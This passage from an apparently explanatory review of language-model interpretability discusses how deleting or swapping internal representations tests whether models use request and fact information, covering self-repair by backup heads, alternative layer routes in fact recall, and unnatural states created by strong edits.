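The separation may also be incomplete. Two dimensions fitted to six countries are unlikely to capture everything the model encodes about continents, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. The remaining difference between Kenya and China could still include information about Africa and Asia. If so, part of the late effect attributed to the "request" would come from the fact.

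A second experiment reduces this problem. Its prompts named two countries and asked for the continent of the first or the second, so the researchers could fit a single "first" versus "second" request direction for all pairs. In Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, deleting this direction did less damage in later layers than in earlier ones, while deleting the continent information still did damage there. Wei and colleagues describe this as a handoff from the request to the fact. In Qwen, deleting the request direction also did more damage than deleting any of nine directions fitted to deliberately wrong labels, a stricter control than random directions.

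The handoff doesn't apply to every way of measuring the request. When the researchers used a separate direction for each pair of countries in the same Qwen task, deleting that direction still had a large effect in the last layers. Those edits were also about five times as large (80 units compared with 16), so it is unclear whether the direction or the size of the edit caused the difference.

The fact itself also seems partly tied to the form of the answer. A change fitted to questions with answers such as "Africa" also shifted answers such as "African" in all three models. Wei and colleagues then told the models to answer in sets of invented codes, for example "dax" for Africa. The models could use 11 of these sets correctly, but the same change had a consistent effect with only one of the 11.

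### Backup pathways

When deleting information leaves the answer unchanged, the model may not use that information, or another part of the network may have compensated for its loss. Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022) found "backup" attention heads in GPT-2, which take over a task only when the usual heads fail. McGrath and colleagues (2023) reported similar self-repair in language models. After Elazar and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers could read it again, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. INLP removes only what a linear probe can find, so later layers may have rebuilt the labels from what was left.

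Hochman and colleagues looked for such alternatives in the recall of facts. They searched for a small set of layers that was enough to produce "German" when only those layers processed Merkel's states and the skipped layers received states for Gates. They then repeated the search without requiring the process to finish by the usual layer, and found a different set for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternatives finished much later, on average at layer 13.9 in Llama and 18.1 in Qwen. They could share layers with the original sets, so the figures don't mean that most facts have two independent routes.

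It is also unclear whether the models use these routes when nobody interferes with them. The routes could be backups or just leftovers from training. In either case, still getting "German" after blocking one layer is poor evidence that the layer normally plays no part in the answer.

One way to check whether later layers repair a deletion is to delete the information again at each of them. Wei and colleagues did this for the shared request direction in Qwen, from layer 32 to layer 36. Repeating the deletion removed only another 0.21% of the model's preference for the right answer, so later layers were not restoring the signal along that direction. They could still have used the request in another form, which would fit the large effect of the pair-specific directions.

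### States that the model never produces

An edit can also create a hidden state that no real prompt would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that this is common across a wide range of methods. Such a state can be harmless if the later layers process it as they would a natural one. But it can also activate pathways that are normally inactive. The answer may then change as the researcher predicted, even though the model doesn't ordinarily work that way.

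Strong edits are probably the riskiest. Ravfogel and colleagues used AlterRep at α = 4, which moves a state to four times its original distance from the probe's dividing line, although they report similar trends at other strengths. In Canby and colleagues' test, AlterRep was most reliable at α = 0.1, which was enough to change the target completely. The experiments involved different properties, so this doesn't show that the stronger edits were misleading, but it does suggest trying the weakest edit that works.

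Swapping states doesn't fully avoid the problem, because a run that has Merkel's states in some layers and Gates's in others could never occur naturally, even though each copied state comes from a real prompt. Hochman and colleagues checked how much this mattered by giving the skipped layers a frozen copy of Merkel's own state instead. In Llama, the alternative routes still needed about nine steps but finished at layer 17.7 instead of 13.9. The researchers suggest that the conflicting information about Gates had made the model settle on Merkel's language earlier. The number of steps therefore seems to be a property of the model, while the finishing layer depends partly on the intervention.
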